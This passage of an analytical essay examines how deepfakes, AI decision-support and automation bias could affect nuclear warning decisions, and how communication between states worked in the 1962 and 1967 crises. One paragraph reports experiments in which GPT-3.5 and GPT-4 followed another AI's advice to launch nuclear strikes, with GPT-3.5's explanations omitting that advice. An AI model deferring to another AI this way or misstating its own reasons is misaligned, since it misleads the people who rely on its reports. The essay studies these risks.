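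| Fake videos believed | Sensor detects nothing | Sensor gives an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| One | 1 in 5 million | 17% |
| Two | 1 in 250,000 | 80% |
| Three | 1 in 12,500 | 99% |

Even three fakes leave an attack extremely unlikely when the sensor detects nothing, but they make officers nearly certain of an attack when the sensor gives a false alarm. The officers' answer therefore works well against a fake that is the only evidence of an attack. It works much less well against one that makes an ambiguous alarm more believable, because the officers already have a sensor reading that seems to support it.

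A second, independent sensor would usually still prevent a mistake. If radars that should have detected an attack found nothing, the estimate in the last row would fall from 99 percent to about 44 percent. A president might then wait, provided the radar data arrived before the decision.

The fake also has to arrive at the right moment. False alarms are secret and usually last minutes, so an outsider cannot plan around them. In a crisis, however, so many fakes may be circulating that some would coincide with any false alarm. An outsider could also plan around an announced missile test. Dumbacher suggests that a deepfake could lead an American leader to mistake a Russian test for the start of an attack. In that case, the sensors would be detecting a real launch, as they did during the Soviet submarine exercise of March 1980.

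The sensors also cannot show whether a rival has decided to attack tomorrow or who set off a dirty bomb, so a fake order or speech could distort strategic warning. Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have satellites that detect missile launches, so their leaders may have less sensor data to check a convincing video against. They also have less time, since a missile fired from one country could reach the other in minutes.

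Dumbacher worries about both AI errors and deepfakes, and recommends that people, not AI tools, continue to report incoming missiles and that participants in emergency conferences consider only verified and unaltered data. Intelligence agencies should also record where AI-derived information came from. Before ordering a first strike, future presidents might have to give intelligence officers time to validate the information.

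Limiting a conference to verified data would keep most fakes out of the official discussion, though it could not stop a fake video from influencing a president who had already seen it. It would also exclude unverified material that can give officials reason to doubt an alarm, such as a live broadcast of a space launch that explains what the satellites have detected. A better rule might let officials use such material to question an alarm but not to confirm one. This would make it harder to recognize a real attack, but officials would still have the sensors for that purpose.

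Dumbacher also claims that nothing but genuine contact between governments has kept nuclear powers from misreading each other in the past. But in the best-known false alarms, the country that received the warning resolved it with its own instruments and judgment. Better contact between governments would therefore not replace a crew's ability to look at the original sensor data.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI can overwhelm leaders with information and amplify weaknesses in human judgment even when the information is true. Authentication would not help in their hypothetical exercise, where AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving and a worried official sees the movement as a possible sign of preparation.

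Slovic and Lin's main evidence is a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. Among those offered a nuclear strike that would end the war but kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent supported it, compared with 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but 40 percent now favored one strike or the other. Slovic and Lin call the similar support in the two groups psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not grow with the number of victims.

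The experiment shows that accurate casualty figures do not guarantee careful judgment, and that the options offered affect what people choose. It does not show that AI makes either problem worse. The participants were members of the public deciding how to end a war, while a president facing a warning would have to decide whether an attack was real. The result is therefore more relevant to what a deceived leader might do next than to how likely a leader is to be deceived.

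In *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), an extract reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project, Lin describes analysts facing large numbers of false but plausible leads, each of which they must treat as potentially meaningful. This is convincing, since even an obvious fake takes time to dismiss. Lin also asserts that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does, but no public case from a nuclear crisis supports this.

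### A third party that wants a war

Cold War strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic nuclear war, and most later regarded it as unlikely. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), the journal article on which the shorter essay is based, Johnson argues that digital technology has made it more plausible. A group that wants nuclear destruction might now find it easier to provoke two nuclear states into war than to build or steal a bomb.

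Johnson describes two ways to do this. The group could hack early warning satellites and radars, though he accepts that this is probably beyond less sophisticated groups for now. It could also manipulate what leaders see and hear, which relies on the human tendency to make fast, intuitive judgments. That tendency becomes stronger when people have too much information or face unfamiliar technology.

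The best evidence for Johnson's argument predates deepfakes. On November 28, 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were still fighting in Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reached Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day. Mukherjee told the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, that there had been no such call. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* later identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison.

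Sheikh's phone call had thus led a nuclear-armed state to mobilize its air force during a real crisis. No public evidence shows that Pakistan's nuclear forces changed their alert level, and India did not respond with an attack. For the hoax to start a catalytic war, Pakistan would have had to strike or visibly prepare to strike, and India would have had to respond before either side discovered the deception. The hoax got as far as it did mainly because an Indian threat was quite believable that night. A caller using a cloned voice would no longer risk being given away by his own voice.

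The same case shows why a third party would find it hard to make such a deception succeed. Both victims have a strong interest in discovering it, and either can deny what the impostor said. The third party has to keep them from checking with each other, or act when they have too little time or trust to do so. Johnson's scenario is therefore most plausible between rivals who already expect an attack and have poor contact with each other. AI makes the deception easier but does not create those conditions.

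### What can be checked in minutes

An official who doubts a video can look for a content signature, run detection software or contact the person it shows. Each check can be quick, but they provide different information. A signature can show who signed the file and whether it has been altered since, detection software estimates whether the video is fabricated, and the person can say whether they said or did what it shows.

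To create a content signature, a camera or editing program calculates a short code from the file and encrypts it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm in under a second that the file was signed with the secret key and has not changed since. C2PA, the most common standard, also records the device or software that made the file and any edits to it.

The signature shows where a file came from but doesn't prove that its contents are true. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew all the certificates for its signing service after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image the camera had not taken. Most footage from a war carries no signature, so the lack of one is little evidence of fabrication. Even when a signature exists, it may not reach the viewer. *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms in October 2025, and only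 YouTube told users that it was not real.

Signatures would be more useful for official statements. If a government signed every video of its leader, an unsigned video of the leader declaring war would immediately look suspicious. But an official in a hurry might publish a real statement without signing it, and a hacker who stole the signing key could sign a fake.

Detection tools look for traces of AI in a file. Some generators hide a watermark in their output, and finding one is strong evidence of a fake. On November 17, 2026, a video appeared to show damage to the bridge between Russia and Crimea after a Ukrainian drone attack. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated 'Sueta' Video Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026), two online tools detected AI in the clip, and one identified the software as Google's. The fact-check appeared the same day, but a president may have only a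 few minutes to decide. A military team could run such tools sooner if somebody had noticed the video and decided to test it.

A serious forger would choose a generator that doesn't watermark its output, so detectors would have to rely on subtler statistical traces, which change as generators improve. The World Economic Forum (2026) wrote that deepfakes no longer had the glitches that once gave them away, and that anyone with a smartphone could make them. Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024. On a standard measure of performance, open-source detectors scored 50 percent lower for video and 48 percent lower for audio than in older tests. Commercial tools did better but did not match human forensic analysts, who were about 90 percent accurate.

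A detector that correctly identifies both real and fake videos 90 percent of the time is not accurate enough to settle whether a nuclear attack is under way. If 19 out of 20 dramatic videos in a crisis are fake, a video that the detector labels as real has only about a 32 percent chance of being real. A genuine recording can also mislead, because it may show an old event or a different place. Analysts can often discover this by comparing buildings and landmarks with other pictures, but this may take hours.

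Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, argues that institutions provide a better defense against deepfakes than digital tools do. In a call-back, for example, the person who receives a suspicious call hangs up and dials a number already on file. Cardin's check with the State Department worked on the same principle. Pakistani officials defended the 2008 call by saying that their caller ID had shown a number at India's foreign ministry. Callers can falsify that display, but a call back to the real number will not normally reach the impostor.

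A president can check a video of a missile attack most quickly by calling the country's own warning crews, who can say within moments whether the sensors have detected a launch. That call would expose a fake if the sensors had raised no alarm. If the crews already had an alarm, they could not say whether the video was genuine, and the president might have to ask the foreign leader shown in it. A call-back can confirm that the right person is speaking, but a leader who had launched an attack would also have reason to deny it.

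## Why people trust or doubt a machine's warning

A president who calls the warning crews about a suspicious video has to decide how far to trust what their machines show. People can err by trusting a machine's output too much, which is called automation bias, or by rejecting it even when it is reliable, which is called algorithm aversion.

Automation bias can lead officers to act on a false alarm that other evidence contradicts. It can also make them miss a real attack because the machine has raised no alarm, which researchers call an error of omission. Algorithm aversion could lead officers to ignore a warning of a real attack, but it can also sustain a false belief that an attack is coming. If people already hold that belief, a machine that correctly shows no threat may be the only thing that could change their minds. During the NORAD computer faults of 1979 and 1980, satellites and radars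 showed no launches. If the faults had made American officers distrust every electronic source, the officers would have lost their best reason to stay calm.

### Accidents in both directions

In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, and killed all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favor of their own mistaken judgment.

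The Navy's investigation suggests that the ship's computers held the right information, but that some of the crew may have misread it or passed it on wrongly, rather than decided not to trust it. The recorded data showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crewmen reported that it was descending and linked it to a military code. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, so an attack from the air seemed plausible. Telling a crew to trust its computers more does not help much if the crew already believes it is acting on their data.

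Errors in the other direction killed three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defense missiles hit two friendly aircraft in separate accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from enemy. The crews' established practice of relying on the automated settings by default made things worse.

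These were conventional weapons with older automation. People supervised them in every case, but their supervision did not prevent either kind of error.

### An experiment with a false nuclear warning

The closest experiment to a false nuclear warning from AI is in Tao's undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarizes in *AI-nuclear integration*. In a survey, 113 people worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each one, they saw 25 early warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

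One of the three groups had no AI. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had manipulated it. One of these groups saw reasonable assessments in all four practice crises, while the other saw the AI fail once by giving a very high risk for a clearly calm crisis.

In the fifth crisis the indicators again looked calm, but the AI gave a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a preemptive strike. The percentages in the table come from Tao. The head counts are inferred, but they are the only ones that fit both the percentages and the total of 113.

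| Group | Launched a nuclear strike | Probable number of people |
|---|---|---|
| AI that had always been right | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |

The AI's advice very probably influenced some people, but the experiment had too few participants to show precisely how many. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the first group and the group without AI runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

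The participants had little reason to defer to the AI. Its assessment rested only on the 25 indicators that they could read themselves. Its record was good but covered just four crises, and a system that is wrong half the time still has about a 6 percent chance of getting four in a row right. Across the experiment, people tended to launch once they put the chance of an enemy attack above about 61 percent. The AI put it at 67 percent, so anyone who adopted its figure was likely to strike, even though that figure leaves a one in three chance that no attack is coming.

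Tao acknowledges the study's limits. A survey is very unlike a warning center, and 68 percent of the participants said they had no significant expertise. The main result comes from a single test crisis. No group received the same bad advice from a human expert, and people might have followed a respected analyst just as readily. In that case, the experiment measured deference to advice in general rather than a special trust in machines.

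Real decision-makers could do better or worse than the survey participants. They would presumably think harder when lives were at stake, and they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would be under far more stress and might face thousands of indicators, too many to check by hand. They might also have watched the system work well for years rather than for four rounds of a survey. Nothing in the thesis shows which of these effects would be stronger.

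Tao also gave the survey to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. When the advice came from the AI with the perfect record, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of the ten runs and GPT-4 in four. GPT-3.5's explanations for five of its nine launches cited the indicators but not the AI's advice. The runs are too few and the models too old to reveal much about current models, but the results show how one AI could falsely seem to confirm another, as in the earlier example of the missile dispersal reports.

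### Identifying aircraft with an AI's help

Larger experiments have used a more ordinary military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

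People with the least background in AI changed their answer after about 20 percent of AI recommendations. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn measured background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They interpret this pattern as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. On this reading, beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and only the well informed trust it about as much as they should.

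The curve is less conclusive than that interpretation suggests. The recommendation was often correct, so a lower rate of changing answers could mean better judgment or just more stubbornness. Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence of better judgment. Among people who had done badly during practice, changes made by those with little background in AI were about as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, while nearly 70 percent of changes made by those with a strong background corrected an error. But the 16 percent figure is an estimate for experts, and the survey included very few of them. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index, and only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly.

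Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points. People's confidence in their own ability had a somewhat larger but still modest effect. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after more than 25 percent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

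When Horowitz and Kahn described both a human analyst and an AI as extensively tested, participants followed the human slightly more often. Some of the deference in Tao's experiment could therefore have had little to do with the adviser being a machine.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The results below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's recommendation by comparing the picture with a guide.

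| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all AI-advised rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all AI-advised rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right against the public's 52 percent, which is hardly better than guessing. This does not obviously explain the gap, because the estimates are adjusted for practice scores, along with differences such as age, sex and background in AI. The cadets changed their answer after 8.5 percent of recommendations from a well-tested adviser, but after only 4.6 percent from one still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference.

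The cause is less certain. Kahn and colleagues think military training and education in AI probably helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar to millions of people. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task did not change. Even so, attitudes to AI advice could easily have changed in those three years.

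Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but this is doubtful. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet their analysis seems to include nearly every round with AI advice. It covers 1,592 rounds, and 702 people playing five easier rounds each, with a four in nine chance of AI advice, would receive it about 1,560 times. If the analysis does include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, someone who was right the first time and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The comparison of how often people followed wrong advice is safer, because nobody could change to a wrong answer they had already given.

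### From aircraft to nuclear warning

The West Point result is encouraging for target identification, where the cadets could see from the shape of a wing that the AI was wrong. But a commander facing a nuclear warning cannot look at the missiles, and can only compare one instrument with another or ask whether an attack makes sense. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of this analysis because participants had no way to verify the advice, and those rounds resemble a nuclear warning more closely.

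The cadets also received wrong advice about half the time, which gave them good reason to stay alert. A military would not field a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People could therefore be more likely to accept the rare mistakes of a better warning system.

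In nuclear warning, this effect would probably differ between the crews and the president. The crews know from daily experience that most alarming readings don't indicate an attack, but the president sees almost none of these readings. An alarm would reach the president only after several groups of experts had failed to dismiss it, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But this filtering also means that the person with the authority to launch has the least experience of the system being wrong.

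The experiment did not test groups or measure errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues note that a military could create the same risk by ordering its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training to reduce personal bias would not help an officer who was following that procedure. The participants were students in their early twenties, who took the survey for a tiny amount of extra course credit. Senior commanders have more experience and more people to consult, but they also have habits formed over decades and much more to lose.

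### People in the president's role

A set of virtual reality studies comes closer to the pressure of a nuclear warning. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. It tests human decisions under pressure, not AI. The research consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations. Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project.

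The journalist Julian Borger tried the simulation and described it in *‘15 minutes to save the world’* (Borger, 2021). A siren sounds and an officer leads the player from the Oval Office to an underground room. A voice reports, with high confidence, that 299 Russian missiles are heading, probably for the American missile silos, and will kill an estimated two million people. A general warns that the United States will lose all its land-based missiles unless the player decides before a clock runs out. The player then receives three options, all nuclear attacks on Russia. The most limited would kill 5 to 15 million people.

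Most players launched, though accounts differ somewhat on how many. Kütt told Borger that "only very few decided not to respond." According to a later interview with Weiner, published as *Inside the Nuclear Decision* (Riles), two-thirds launched, even when they had heard that the information was uncertain or might be a false alarm. Some players may have delayed, as Borger did by ordering an attack only after missiles had landed and confirmed the warning. That would count as a response but not as a launch on warning. Neither account gives the number of participants or separates the students from the professionals, so the two-thirds figure is only a rough guide.

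Weiner told Borger that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that some seemed to pick an option just to get the experience over with. In the interview with Riles, she said that people fell back on the language and habits of institutions, and tried to protect military assets more than human lives. In a lecture that Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025) summarized, Weiner argued that emotion and intuition dominate such decisions, and that people may form preferences on the spot.

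The simulation's script explains some of these launches. At one point an aide asks how the player could face the country after failing to respond, and the documents on the desk list only ways to attack. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment in which Weiner tested the effect of such a list. More people chose not to launch when the list explicitly included that option. Many of them would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest casualties, so they had apparently wanted to hold back but had not thought of refusing all the options.

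Because the list affected people's choices, the studies' results cannot be read as a forecast of how often presidents would launch. The studies are still useful, because a real president might receive a similar list. AI decision-support software that ranked several strikes and left out waiting could push a leader toward launching even if every fact it presented were correct. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, recommend that nuclear-armed states design decision-support systems, training and safeguards around the limits of human judgment, and listing the option to wait would be an easy start.

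The studies cannot show whether players would trust an AI more or less than a human officer, because none of them compared the two. They do suggest that doubt alone does not produce restraint. Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, and the aides replied that it was impossible to be sure. Many players heard something similar and launched anyway. Eliminating a president's automation bias would therefore help only if the president also considered waiting an acceptable response to an uncertain warning.

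### Training with simulated failures

Tao's experiment suggests letting people see the system fail badly in training. The launch rate was 9.1 percent when one of four practice crises included a failure, compared with 31.4 percent when none did. Tao calls the evidence tentative but recommends simulations that show operators several kinds of failure. The idea makes sense, because someone who has nearly acted on a system's mistake will probably remember it during an alarm, while someone who has only read about such mistakes may not. Petrov doubted the Soviet satellites because he knew them well, and such training would try to give other officers some of that knowledge.

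The launch rate after the failure was almost the same as with no AI. But because the groups were small, the true difference between the two rates could plausibly be as much as 13 percentage points in either direction. Some automation bias may therefore have remained.

A greater uncertainty is how long the effect lasts. Participants saw the AI fail and took the test within the same survey, probably minutes apart, whereas a warning officer might go months after training without seeing the software fail. To find out whether the training still helped, researchers would have to retest the same people after weeks and months and compare them with colleagues who had seen no failure. They would also need to learn how often to repeat the training. Too many simulated failures could teach officers to treat every surprising alarm as another exercise, which would be dangerous in a real attack.

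The AI also failed in the same way in practice as in the test, each time reporting a high risk when the indicators looked calm. People who learn to spot that contradiction may not notice a different error, such as the system missing a real attack or writing a fluent report that its sources do not support, like the one about the Chinese ship.

It is also unclear whether the participants became more discerning or just more suspicious. The test crisis contained only a false alarm, so someone who ignored the AI completely would have done as well as someone who weighed its advice carefully. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people grew more distrustful of a system after it failed, even when it was normally very reliable. If failure training works that way, people would act on fewer false alarms but dismiss more correct reports. Suspicion of the computers would not have helped a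 ship in the position of the Vincennes.

A proper test would therefore include false alarms, real attacks and correct reports that nothing is happening, in random order. It would use serving officers, ideally in teams, and give some of them the same advice from a human analyst. Success would mean trained officers rejected more false warnings without rejecting more true ones. Such a test is feasible with an imaginary system but harder to arrange with the tools militaries actually use, because those are classified, as the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) points out.

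The same article gives reason to think that simulations can leave a lasting impression. Proud Prophet, an American wargame in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked the participants, and it contributed to a shift in U.S. policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Richard Burt, a former American arms control negotiator, said that people come out of the Nuclear Biscuit changed. But no one measured, in either case, whether remembering the game helped participants judge a machine's warning better a year later.

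The training would also have to reach warning crews, commanders and presidents. Crews and commanders already take part in exercises, so adding AI failures to these would be fairly simple. But according to Borger, the Nuclear Biscuit researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill of the launch decision. Other presidents had sometimes joined discussions around a table, but more often they sent someone else.

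## What communication between states did in past crises

Training can help people judge a warning better, but they also need information about what the other government has done, which that government can provide. It can announce a test or an exercise beforehand so that others do not mistake it for an attack. During a crisis, it can answer questions about what its forces are doing. Afterwards, it can use messages to help repair trust, which makes it easier to judge the next doubtful signal calmly.

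It is better to judge whether diplomacy prevented a nuclear war by looking at what each message said, when it arrived and whether it changed anyone's decision. People who claim that diplomacy worked often treat the existence of a letter or a hotline as proof.

### Cuba, October 1962

In the Cuban missile crisis, American photographs showed Soviet missiles on the island, so the crisis was not a false alarm. The danger was that one side would attack, or would mistake a move by the other for the start of an attack. The U.S. Navy had set up a "quarantine" to stop Soviet ships from bringing more weapons, and President Kennedy was considering air strikes on the missile sites.

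On October 26 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote a long letter proposing a way to end the crisis. A messenger delivered it to the American Embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., according to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). The embassy translated it and sent it on by telegram. Another copy, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), shows that it went to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours after reaching the embassy.

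Khrushchev compared the crisis to a knot in a rope that would get tighter the harder both sides pulled. He offered to declare that Soviet ships would carry no arms to Cuba if Kennedy declared that the United States would not invade. He only implied that the missiles would leave, writing that Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be there and that the question of the weapons would look different. He also insisted that the weapons were defensive. Kennedy had good reason to be wary, because Soviet officials had hidden the missiles from Washington for weeks.

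The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's answer, the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), went out at 8:05 p.m. on October 27 and dealt almost entirely with the first letter. After the words "As I read your letter," Kennedy gave Khrushchev specific terms to accept, which were clearer than Khrushchev's own offer. The Soviet Union would remove the weapons under United Nations supervision, and the United States would lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion.

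That evening the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* that the attorney general was more upset than he had ever seen him. The United States had lost a reconnaissance plane over Cuba that day, and its generals wanted permission to fire back. Robert Kennedy said that firing back could start a chain reaction. If the United States bombed the missile sites, he said, the Soviet Union would respond somewhere in Europe, and millions of people would die.

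When Dobrynin asked about the missiles in Turkey, Robert Kennedy answered that the president could have them out in four to five months but could not say so publicly, because a decision that looked like a trade would badly damage NATO. Only two or three other people in Washington knew of the offer. Kennedy asked for an answer the next day, calling this a request, not an ultimatum, and gave Dobrynin the number of a direct telephone line to the White House. Dobrynin's own report travelled more slowly. He later recalled that the embassy sent its coded telegrams through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger.

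On October 28 Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's acceptance, the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*. In it, Khrushchev announced an order to dismantle the weapons, crate them and return them to the Soviet Union. The *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) shows that Kennedy replied the same afternoon, without waiting for the official text. Two days later, Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding on Turkey, on the condition that nobody mention a connection with Cuba, according to Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962).

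These messages very probably changed Khrushchev's decision, or at least let him make it when he did. He said he was withdrawing the missiles because the United States had promised not to invade Cuba. Leaders choose reasons that make a retreat look respectable, and the threat of an American attack must have weighed heavily too. But the letters gave him terms to accept, which a threat alone would not have done.

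It is less certain that the secret promise about Turkey persuaded Khrushchev to retreat. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked with Soviet records, concluded that he had already decided to do so when he heard about it. Dobrynin's report may still have made him hurry.

The crisis also shows a conflict between speed and secrecy. Radio was the fastest way for the leaders to reach each other, but anyone could listen. They could settle the public terms by broadcast, but the concession that would have split NATO had to go through a private conversation and a coded telegram.

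On October 26 a Soviet embassy officer discussed terms similar to those in Khrushchev's letter with the American television journalist John Scali, and the White House thought this confirmed what Khrushchev meant. Later research in Soviet archives suggested that the officer had no authority to offer anything. The mistake did no harm because it made a peaceful reading more believable, but a similar conversation about war plans could have made a hostile reading more believable.

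### Events that neither leader controlled

While Kennedy's advisers worked on the reply on October 27, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union. The pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had flown to the North Pole to collect radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and at about noon Washington time he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula, opposite Alaska (National Security Archive, 2008).

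Soviet fighters took off to intercept Maultsby but could not shoot him down. The Alaskan air defense command sent up two fighters with nuclear-armed missiles to bring him home. Americans monitoring Soviet radio traffic could follow the chase, but nobody told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara until 1:41 p.m. By then, Maultsby had run out of fuel and was gliding toward Alaska. The president heard four minutes later. The officials who could have explained the flight to the Soviet government did not know about it until the plane had left Soviet airspace.

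An Air Force general later recalled McNamara shouting that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the National Security Archive points out that the hotline did not exist until after the crisis.

Khrushchev raised the flight in his message of October 28, writing that the plane could "easily" have been taken for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied that afternoon, explained what the plane had been doing, and expressed regret. By then Maultsby had been on the ground for more than a day. The exchange probably helped to repair trust, but it played no part in keeping Soviet commanders from mistaking the plane for the first bomber of an attack.

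Moscow had similar trouble controlling events in Cuba. Soviet officers there shot down the other U-2 without Moscow's permission. The written report to Khrushchev from his defense minister, Malinovsky (1962), is marked 10:45 the next morning. Robert Kennedy was describing to Dobrynin the consequences of a shootdown that Khrushchev had not ordered.

An advance warning failed to prevent a misunderstanding at sea. On October 24 Washington told Moscow that American ships would drop small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface, but Soviet submariners later said they never received this information. On October 27 American ships dropped such charges around the submarine B-59, which was submerged, out of contact and carrying a nuclear torpedo. Some of those aboard recalled that the captain at first thought a war might have begun. His fellow officers persuaded him to surface.

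### The hotline in June 1967

The delays of 1962 helped persuade both governments to set up a hotline for urgent messages between leaders. At first it carried only typed text. The first substantive message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on June 5, 1967, according to the *Editorial Note* of the State Department's Office of the Historian. Israel had attacked Egypt that morning, starting the Six-Day War, and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson about a ceasefire.

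A message between governments had helped cause the crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) recounts how the Soviet leadership falsely told Egypt on May 12 that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt had reason to trust the report because it came from an ally, and it moved its army into the Sinai two days later.

Another false report soon threatened to draw in the superpowers. Egypt claimed that American planes had joined the Israeli attack, and Soviet media repeated the charge. Johnson objected over the hotline in the *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* of June 6 and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are." The Soviet government then asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had taken part. No American planes had, and Simon and Simon found that the charge disappeared from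 Soviet media.

Johnson's answer to the accusation was useful because, besides denying it, he pointed to something that Soviet sailors could check for themselves. The effect was limited, since Kosygin had never believed the story and did not tell Johnson the result of the inquiry. American diplomats therefore kept arguing against an accusation that Moscow had privately dismissed.

Two days later, the hotline carried its best-known message after Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast. American officials did not at first know who was responsible, and American carriers prepared to send armed planes toward the Egyptian coast to defend the ship. Soviet observers might have thought the United States was entering the war.

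Martin's *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet* (1967) and the documents published with it are enough to build a fairly exact timeline. The times below are in Washington time.

| June 8, 1967 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:45 a.m. | Planned launch of the armed aircraft |
| 10:15 a.m. | A State Department official telephones the Soviet embassy to explain the flight |
| 10:40 a.m. | The fleet commander orders the aircraft back |
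| 11:00 a.m. | The official tells the embassy that Israel was responsible; Johnson approves a hotline message |
| 11:15 a.m. | The first aircraft would have been due at the ship |
| 11:24 a.m. | The hotline message reaches Moscow |
| 12:23 p.m. | Kosygin's answer reaches Washington |

The hotline explanation arrived 44 minutes after the order recalling the planes. Simon and Simon write that Kosygin first learned of the attack from the hotline, although the Soviet embassy had been told an hour earlier. He passed Johnson's explanation to President Nasser of Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

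Johnson's message was also not completely accurate. He wrote that investigation was the "sole purpose" of the flight, but Martin had authorized the pilots to destroy the attackers if they had to. If the pilots had done so, Kosygin would have been less likely to believe Johnson's next message.

American officials were delighted with the exchange. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow called it one of the reasons the link existed. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators the next day that the United States had used the hotline "for the purpose for which it was invented," according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions* (1967). But he wrongly said that Washington had first used it when Egypt was the suspect and then again to correct this. The first hotline message about the attack already named Israel, and the earlier explanation had gone to the embassy by telephone.

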